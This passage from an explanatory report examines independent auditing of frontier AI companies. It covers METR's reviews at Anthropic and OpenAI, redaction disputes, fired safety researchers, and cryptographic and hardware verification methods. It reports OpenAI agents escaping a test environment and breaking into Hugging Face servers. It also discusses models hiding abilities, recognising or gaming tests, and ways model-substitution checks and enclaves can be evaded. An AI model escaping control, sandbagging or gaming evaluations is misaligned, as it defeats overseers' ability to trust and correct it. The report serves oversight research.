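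Chiodo and Edwards also distrust Amodei's plan to let Anthropic redact sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Amodei said the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A third party could settle disputes over redaction, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends arbitration.

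A more fundamental objection is that evaluators shield companies from criticism. Some campaigners for strict regulation argue that developers should have to prove their models safe, whereas under the current system outsiders have to prove them dangerous. Meanwhile, a developer can advertise that independent experts tested its product. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites the audits under a New York City law on hiring software, which were apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

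Defenders answer that lawmakers can more easily require evaluations if capable evaluators and working methods already exist. That is a good reason to keep developing evaluations, but the public can still misread them. A company can easily turn "We found no evidence of danger in three weeks" into "independently tested" in its announcement, so the limits of an audit need to appear alongside its conclusion.

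There are also too few qualified auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and developers can usually pay these experts far more than auditors can. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes training academics, including graduate students, for part-time audit work. It also notes that an auditor could face legal claims far larger than its fee. This might drive auditors away from the riskiest systems, where the public needs them most.

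AI also has no established system for accrediting auditors of the most advanced models. A September accord between the White House and AI companies calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out or what independence means, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from stricter rules. She argues that an assessor's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the safeguards. She also thinks that neither technical evaluators nor traditional assurance firms are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

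Accrediting auditors for technical skill will be difficult while expert teams still misjudge models with planted flaws. An accreditor that certified today's methods could protect bad ones. Rules on conflicts of interest, payment and disclosure could come first, because they don't depend on solving these scientific problems.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

About two weeks after the Forum published its letter, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two had come from evaluation bodies. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute.

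The dispute involved METR's investigation of an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI for the investigation, and Balesni also worked on it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details.

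*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom the company had fired. They say they acted within the company's working norms at the time and deny being the source of a leak to the press. They feared that their former colleagues would stop raising concerns and working openly with outside experts if conduct that was normal one month could get them suddenly fired the next. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

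OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also denied abandoning a recent safety commitment, which the researchers worried it might do.

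Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled or which policy they broke. The accounts might be partly compatible, if the three shared something they considered necessary for safety work and the company considered off limits. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an employee who saw them might now hesitate to answer an auditor's questions.

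The Forum's conditions would not have prevented this. They call for candid conversations with staff and protect evaluators from retaliation, but they don't protect the employees who talk to evaluators. Anthropic's agreement with METR about its own incidents partly addresses this gap by allowing employees to share confidential information with the investigators. A stronger agreement would also specify in advance what staff may not share, and let someone other than their employer decide whether they had broken that rule.

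## What happened when auditors were let inside AI companies

METR, whose investigation figured in OpenAI's dismissals, has published accounts of its work with several developers, including what each company let it see and say. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in pilot risk assessments. METR takes no payment from developers, though it accepts access and free use of their models. In August 2026 it reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Developers therefore have little financial influence over METR, but they still decide how much it can see and publish.

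| | Pilot review, October 2025 | Exercise of February to March 2026 | Review of October 20, 2026 | Assessment of November 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What METR saw | Unredacted risk report, some internal documents, answers to questions, one interview | Internal models and their written reasoning; other non-public evidence | The internal version of the risk report | The private risk report, extensive internal data, about 15 interviews |
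| Staff and time | A small team, about ten weeks | A four-week window | Three authors, a fairly light review | The equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks |
| Company's power over publication | Review under a confidentiality agreement | Approval of any non-public evidence, but no editorial control | Veto and redaction | Redaction of anything non-public |
| What the company removed from METR's text | Nothing | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
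| Conclusion | Sabotage risk was low | Six main findings about the risk from AI agents inside the companies | Risk was probably low, but the report could not confidently rule out misalignment | Models were improving about twice as fast as before |
| What the public could check | The published part of Anthropic's argument | The joint report, but not the private one for each company | METR's reasoning, against the public risk report | The headline estimate, but not most of the key evidence |

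### The pilot review of 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of its pilot sabotage report. In the draft, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and a similar model posed very little risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team also received a critique by Anthropic staff, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 was below a danger threshold.

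METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that the company had not trained the model in a way that would hide its abilities. Another was that METR's access was enough to match the best performance anyone had seen from the model inside the company. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately.

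METR had interviewed only one Anthropic employee when it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's, but one interview is weak evidence for a company of Anthropic's size.

METR's follow-up questions were more useful. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but someone at Anthropic hadn't checked closely enough, and a reader of the published report could not have asked for those details. METR still had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into the newer model.

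An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had addressed many of the original issues, and some of those in the final version were new. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic placed too much confidence in tests that the model might have recognised.

Anthropic also asked METR to publicly assess its redactions. METR found them small, clearly marked and reasonable on balance. It said only the redactions of computing power estimates and of some details of how the two models differed affected its assessment, and it persuaded Anthropic to summarise this material. Under their confidentiality agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and changed nothing. The public still cannot read Anthropic's answers to the list of assumptions, so it has to trust METR's account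 of them.

### From one company's report to four companies

A review of a risk report starts from what the company chose to argue. In a November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) announced that it would take a different approach, assessing each company as a whole instead of one model at a time and combining the results into public assessments of the industry.

The first attempt covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI starting to operate outside the company's control. According to METR's summary of the terms, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read those models' written reasoning and study non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company approved which of its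 non-public evidence could appear in the joint public report, but none had editorial control.

Approval still gives a company considerable influence, because fewer people are persuaded by a critical finding without its evidence. To address this, METR put a redaction statement at the top of the public report, telling readers that the companies had withheld nothing important to the conclusions except where the text said so. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends this kind of statement, though readers have to take METR's word that it is accurate.

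METR also continued to review Anthropic's own documents. In March, METR (2026) published a review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 after reading the unredacted version. The May review found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, which shows that a reader can find weaknesses by examining a company's argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, but METR (2026) judged that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such questions poorly. The argument also overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automated it.

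In its report, Anthropic had summarised the survey, its internal tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR had seen some of the underlying evidence through other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report. The May review therefore lacked one of the pilot's more useful features, an outsider's opinion on what the company had withheld.

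### The review that Anthropic could have vetoed

On October 20, 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examines that section of the August report. Claude Mythos 5 had reviewed the same section in 24 minutes. The three reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact any part of their review or stop its publication.

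After hearing from Anthropic, METR made small changes, mostly to wording, but did not alter its conclusions. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

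Anthropic deserves credit for not blocking an embarrassing review when it could have. But if a developer vetoed a review, the public might never learn that it had existed, so readers can infer little from published reviews about how often companies use this power.

Even this limited access affected METR's conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

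### Estimating the speed-up from outside

If AI systems help build better AI systems, progress could move too fast for safety work or governments to keep up. Outsiders therefore want to know how much AI is already speeding up research inside the leading companies.

In July 2026 a METR researcher tried to work this out from one published figure. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of the year its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. METR (2026) carries the calculation, which uses several standard economic models. The simplest, called Cobb-Douglas, treats research output as a product of coding and everything else:

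output = (coding)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If that share was 50%, and the amount of other work stayed the same, eight times as much code would raise output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. In all the researcher's models, this factor is above 2.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If researchers used to spend a third of their time on coding, the same formula gives 2. It also gives 2 if the share was half but AI-written code is so wordy that only half of it counts. Colleagues at METR disagreed with the estimate. Even if researchers get twice as much done, their company's models may not improve twice as fast, because experiments also need computing power. To learn more, METR had to see the company's internal data.

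### The assessment of November 5

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They read internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI, and interviewed about 15 people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the result.

The main measurement compares two rates of progress. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into a single scale. METR looked at how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025:

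acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before it

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic made nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic might tune its models to such tests less than its rivals do.

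METR combined this with its other evidence and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than most real work. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

It also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This is the least certain of the estimates, because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. A company can also speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people, and METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

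Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that on September 12, in the middle of the assessment, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The company had a reason to want a high figure, since investors might welcome faster progress, and a reason to want a low one, since Amodei had called faster progress dangerous. METR's comparison covers about a year, most of it before his appeal, so it can't show whether Anthropic slowed down in response.

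### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare two versions of what Anthropic had written. In the public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that this speedup is relative to working without AI.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private version's figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

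METR seems right about this. Anthropic could defend the wording of its public statement, since its central estimate was below 2 and it expected the true value to be lower still. But a gap of 0.03 is not meaningful when reasonable analyses of similar data range from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers of the public report would have concluded that Anthropic had ruled out a doubling, when privately it had not.

It would be a mistake, though, to read METR's own "around twice" as proof that Anthropic was wrong. METR compared recent progress with earlier progress, whatever the cause, while Anthropic was estimating the effect of AI alone. If progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, a rough figure for AI's contribution is

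1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

which is still below 2. If progress tripled, the figure would be 2.6, and if it rose by 30%, about 1.2. AI was already helping somewhat in METR's earlier period, which would push all three up. So METR's numbers are compatible with Anthropic's public sentence, but they don't justify its confidence.

The wording mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anyone judging how close Anthropic was to the threshold would have needed the private wording, and learned of it only because METR had read both versions.

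### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them.

Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a more serious reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because a detailed account of how one company used AI to speed up its research would help rivals do the same, and that would spread the danger if such speed is dangerous. But the reason covers almost everything an outsider would need to check the estimate, and withholding that information also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Readers can't tell how much Anthropic would have withheld if it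 had cared only about safety.

METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to make of it. Two competent teams could therefore study the same files and reach different answers. The public has only one team's answer and cannot see how close the decision was.

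The review that Anthropic could have vetoed was published in full, while the assessment with the deepest access was published without most of its best evidence. The difference probably comes more from the material than from the terms. Jurkovic and colleagues criticised an argument, much of which was already public. The November team studied the research process, which Anthropic has the most reason to hide. If so, giving auditors more access will tend to widen the gap between what they know and what they can publish, even when a company acts in good faith.

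### The terms announced on October 15

When Anthropic announced its new arrangement with METR in October, the November assessment had been under way for two months. Anthropic supplied METR with company computers and office space. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR employees were to have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

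Giving up the veto is a real change from the terms of the review published five days later, which METR had agreed to before the announcement. A developer that can only redact leaves a visible gap, and METR can tell readers that something was removed. The gap in the November assessment was large.

Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. It asks that they have expertise in testing advanced models, own no shares in the company and not depend on it. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun discussions with Hugging Face and others.

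Accenture is the surprising choice because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic under which about 30,000 of its staff would train to use Claude in work for clients. Accenture could pass Anthropic's test of independence because it is so large that it hardly depends on Anthropic. It would have more trouble meeting the Forum's condition that evaluators do no other significant business with the developer.

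### OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI has also let outsiders in, but for shorter periods. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR published the results on October 22. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic for three weeks in the spring.

OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The data it provided had limitations, and it invited METR back twice to see more and run further experiments. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but a company that plans two days for an inquiry into one of the industry's most serious incidents limits in advance how much investigators can find out. METR had eight weeks, with a possible extension, to investigate Anthropic's incidents.

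The October project at OpenAI took about 6 person-weeks of staff time, and the November assessment at Anthropic took about 27. This is a rough comparison because the two had different purposes, and a narrow test can be thorough in much less time than a study of a whole company's research. Still, six people with standing access can follow up on a surprising answer the next morning, while visitors first need permission to return.

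By taking part in the exercise of early 2026, Google and Meta showed that they can give an evaluator internal models and confidential evidence. Microsoft and xAI are not on METR's list of partners for pilot assessments, though they may work with other evaluators. The companies that signed the September accord with the White House could keep their promise of independent assessment by giving evaluators a desk and a staff badge, or by allowing them a week of queries to a nearly finished model. To compare these assessments, outsiders would need to know how long each one lasted, what the evaluators saw and who could remove material from the report. METR publishes these details about its own work, and other evaluators should do the same under the AEF-1 standard.

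### What government institutes have seen

Government institutes began testing models before release earlier than evaluators began working inside AI companies. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their most advanced models. A year later, the American and British institutes published joint results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed in December 2024 by results for OpenAI's o1. The institutes had received both models before release.

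The two institutes later got deeper access. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given them versions of its models with and without safeguards, documents on how the safeguards worked, and the scores that its filters assigned to conversations. OpenAI reported that the American institute had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. When an evaluator reports a flaw privately, the company can fix it before attackers learn of it, but the public then hears about it from the company, if at all.

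The commitments were voluntary, and companies interpreted them differently. Google DeepMind told *Time* magazine in August 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the British institute only after releasing it. Testing after release can still uncover problems, but not in time to delay the launch of an unsafe product.

Unlike METR, government testers may have classified knowledge about weapons, and they can warn other parts of the state without waiting for a developer to approve a public report. But governments' priorities change with their political leaders. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. A nonprofit with its own donors is less exposed to such changes, although it cannot require companies to give it access.

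### Whether access produces evidence

Supporters of embedded auditors often compare them to financial auditors. Investors accept a financial auditor's short opinion partly because accounting's detailed rules should lead two auditors with the same books to much the same result.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published in September, AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test of its values only because it learned in training to beat such tests. Even an evaluator with full access therefore has to make a judgement. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public because the field cannot develop standards if others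 cannot see the basis for that judgement.

The November assessment supports her. METR had good access, no payment from Anthropic and 11 weeks, and still could not narrow its estimate of the speed-up further than 1.3 to 3. Outsiders cannot repeat an analysis when the data is redacted. If outside economists and computer scientists could see the data METR saw, some of them might find a better way to analyse it. EconoTimes reported a related comment on the October terms from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

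But Cotra's proposal conflicts with Anthropic's reason for the redactions. Some of the evidence about how fast a company is automating its research also shows how to do it. Publishing all of it would be reckless if the worst fears about that speed are correct, and a company that held those fears would have good reason to refuse.

Some evidence is less risky to publish. A company could, for example, release its index scores over time without explaining how it achieved them, so that anyone could recalculate the acceleration of 1.9 and argue about the method. It could publish more after a delay, since details that would help a rival this month may be out of date in a year. For material that has to stay secret, a second evaluator could analyse the same files without seeing METR's answer. If the two teams agreed, the public would have more reason to believe a figure it cannot check, and if one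 found 1.3 and the other 3, readers would learn how much the result depended on the evaluator.

Each extra team also adds a way for secrets to get out. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Its staff now work on Anthropic's computers, which should reduce that risk, but the company being audited therefore runs the machines its auditors use.

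## How claims can be checked without revealing secrets

An auditor working on a developer's computers sees more of the developer's secrets but may also expose its own confidential test questions. If they end up in the developer's logs, the developer could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the problem of mutual privacy. Let P be the information that one side wants to keep private and R the information that it needs from the other, with M for the developer and E for the evaluator. Mutual privacy is a problem when

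P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need the weights, the training data or a version of the model without safeguards. The developer doesn't strictly need the test questions, but it wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the easiest way to find out is to watch the questions arrive.

At present, evaluations usually protect the developer's privacy at the expense of the evaluator's. Evaluators mostly send their questions to the company's servers, and can't check a promise that the company won't keep the questions. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles for AI models, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars recognised the US emissions test from signs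 such as steering wheel position. Volkswagen could hardly have written that software without knowing the test in detail.

Evaluators can find less when they keep their own methods secret, too. After METR's predecessor audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. The two sides could also let a neutral party see everything, but they would have to agree on one and trust it. Three technical tools reduce the trust they need.

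| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What a reader must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | Encrypted weights and encrypted test | A signed score, tied to that model and that test | The chip's maker, and whoever can physically reach the chip | Small on suitable AI chips, large on ordinary processors |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights, a prompt and a reply | A proof that a particular model gives that reply | The mathematics and the checking software | Tens of times the cost of running the model |
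| Statistical test | Replies from the known model and from the public service | An estimate of how easily chance could explain the differences | That the known model's replies are genuine | Ordinary queries |

### A secret test on a secret model

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts its memory, so the computer's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. In a process called attestation, the chip uses this key to sign a statement of exactly which software it is running, and anyone can check the signature.

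Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an audit on this idea.

1. The enclave starts up from publicly available software, creates a fresh encryption key and signs a statement covering both.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the statement. The developer then sends its encrypted weights, and the auditor its encrypted questions and marking code.
3. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and produces a single overall score.
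4. It also calculates a hash of the model and of the test. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one weight changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows how to make a different file with the same one.
5. The chip signs the score together with the hashes, and the result goes into a public log.

Neither the developer nor the auditor sees the other's files. Limiting the output to one score makes it hard for anyone to extract the model's weights, but it also leaves an auditor who wants to understand a failure with no transcripts to read.

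The prototype was slow because the Amazon service it used had no AI chips. It ran a compressed version of a small Llama model at under two tokens a second. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 for a fuller version on an ordinary AI chip. Nvidia's chips can now form part of an enclave. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the extra cost at under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion, so cost is no longer a good reason for a developer to refuse.

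Developers have moved from testing stand-in models to testing their own. In an early pilot, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by the privacy-software nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic supplied an open model in place of its own, and Britain's AI Security Institute supplied biology questions. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test on one of its own closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the questions came from the private part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and the enclave ran on an Nvidia chip in Google's cloud. The model was small and fairly old by then, but its weights were real trade secrets and the questions were private.

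The chip's location matters, though, because enclaves are not designed to be secure against someone who can physically tamper with the machine. In October 2025 American academics described an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing less than $1,000 reads the traffic between a processor and its memory. They used it to extract signing keys and forge attestations. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned both the model being tested and the building that housed the chip. Nothing suggests that Google interfered, but a sceptic would want the chip somewhere else, or evidence that someone independent had secured the data centre.

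Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' chips, so that readers can decide which signature to trust. This would make a score harder to fake, but a flaw in any one of the chips could expose both the weights and the questions.

### A proof that hides the weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation is correct without showing them its secret inputs, and without anyone having to trust a chip. In outline, a proof about a model's reply works like this:

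1. The developer publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one exact set of weights.
2. It runs the model and records every step of the calculation.
3. It turns the record into two polynomials that are identical only if every step is correct and uses the committed weights.
4. A hash of what the developer has already fixed picks a point at random, so the developer can't choose a convenient one. The checker compares the two polynomials there.
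5. Random numbers mask the values that the checker sees, so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

The comparison is convincing because two different polynomials of degree d can have equal values at no more than d points. If there are q points to choose from,

chance that a false claim passes ≤ d/q

If d is one million and q is 2⁶⁴, the chance is about 1 in 18 trillion. Real systems combine many such checks, but this principle is why a checker doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation.

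Until recently such proofs were too slow to be practical for large models. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which the company built with researchers from several universities and firms. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one chip. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the other measurements. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary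 processor. Producing it takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model.

FlashProve proves something narrower than "this model wrote this reply". Solberg (2026), who built a competing system, points out in *Sable* that by default FlashProve checks only the model's single most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of the reply, but by a looser standard. It doesn't check the random choice that models usually make among likely words, and the proof could still pass if someone cut the reply short.

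The model in the proof also differs from the one customers use. Chips run models with rounded decimals, and the rounding can depend on the chip and on which other requests it is handling. Proofs need exact whole numbers, so FlashProve works on a whole-number approximation of the model. On two collections of text, the approximation's top-ranked next token differed from the original's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. An honest company might therefore be unable to prove a reply it gave. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that each such failure would leak a little information about the hidden calculation.

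Solberg proposes serving customers the whole-number version itself. Sable proves every token, including the random choices, for up to 16,384 tokens, at 41 to 50 times the cost of running the model. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Song would instead keep the original model and check a random sample of its steps, allowing for rounding. At his default settings, a company could get just under half of the calculation wrong and still pass. Lowering that limit from a half to a tenth makes a proof about 6.6 times as expensive. Nobody can yet prove every token of a closed model's reply, on the exact calculation that customers get, for a model close to the size of the leading ones.

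Readers also have to trust the software. Anthropic had a computer check the mathematical proofs of FlashProve's main guarantees, but does not promise that the paper, the checked version and the running code all match. A bug in the checking program could let a false proof through, and a bug in the proving program could leak the weights. However, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the method relies on hash functions and that Anthropic expects it to withstand quantum computers.

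A more basic limitation for audits is that the developer runs the model and so sees the questions. Bucknall and colleagues criticized earlier zero-knowledge proposals for this, and the criticism also applies to FlashProve. An auditor who needs to keep the questions secret would do better with an enclave.

### Whether the public gets the same model

An outsider can look for a swapped model without special hardware or proofs. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin sent the same prompts many times to a model they held themselves and to a commercial service that claimed to offer it. They measured the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which they had the same character. If S is the average similarity between replies, the difference between the two sources is

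D = S(own, own) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(own, service)

If both sources run the same model, replies from different sources are about as similar as replies from the same source, and D is near zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each source but only 0.4 between them, D is 0.4. Shuffling the source labels on the replies many times shows how large D would be by chance alone.

With about ten replies per prompt, the test typically caught an altered model 77% of the time. In 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave replies that differed from those of Meta's released weights. Some differences may have had innocent causes, such as compression to save memory.

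The test is much weaker against occasional substitution. If a service uses another model for a share s of requests, D shrinks to s² times its value under full substitution. Swapping the model for 5% of requests therefore reduces D to 1/400 of that value. The company might also recognise the repeated prompts as a test and answer them with the advertised model. Will Cai and colleagues reported in 2025 that methods which rely only on text struggle with subtle or deliberately evasive substitution, and Song considers low rates of substitution undetectable by such methods.

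Other methods use the model's internal activity. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a compact fingerprint of that activity with each reply, and a checker reruns the model to see whether the fingerprints match. Song objects that the checker needs the weights, the hidden instructions and sometimes the random numbers used, which customers of a closed model never have. An auditor inside the company could have them, so the method may suit embedded auditors better than the public.

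### One example: the audited model and the deployed one

Suppose a model running in an enclave refuses 970 of 1,000 dangerous requests. The chip signs a statement that the model with hash 7c1e… scored 970 on the test with hash b402…, and the statement goes into the public log.

In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the developer loads its model into another enclave to serve customers. This enclave calculates the model's hash, compares it with the hash in the log and stops if the two differ. The customer then gets each reply with a signature that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit score.

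The hash needs to cover everything that affects an answer, including the weights, the system prompt, the filters and any rule that sends some requests to another model. When Anthropic's biology filters failed to cover its contractor platforms, a hash of the weights alone would still have matched, because the problem lay outside the model. Microsoft's confidential AI service goes part of the way by publishing which versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

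But a hash that covers more of the system changes more often. Correcting a typo in the system prompt would mean the hash no longer matched the audited version. A developer that updates its product every week would need an automatic test that is easy to rerun after each update, or an auditor with authority to approve small changes without a new audit.

Compression causes a similar problem. Schnabl and colleagues let a developer audit a compressed copy of its model, with a signature showing that the copy came from the original. In their trial, the compressed Llama answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the fuller version. The setups also differed in other ways, but a signature showing where a copy came from doesn't guarantee that it behaves like the original. An auditor should test the version that customers will get.

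Zero-knowledge proofs offer another way to make the link, because the auditor and the customers can check replies against the same commitment. The company wouldn't have to prove every reply. If it secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of requests, and an inspector demanded proofs for 60 past replies chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one swapped reply would be

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

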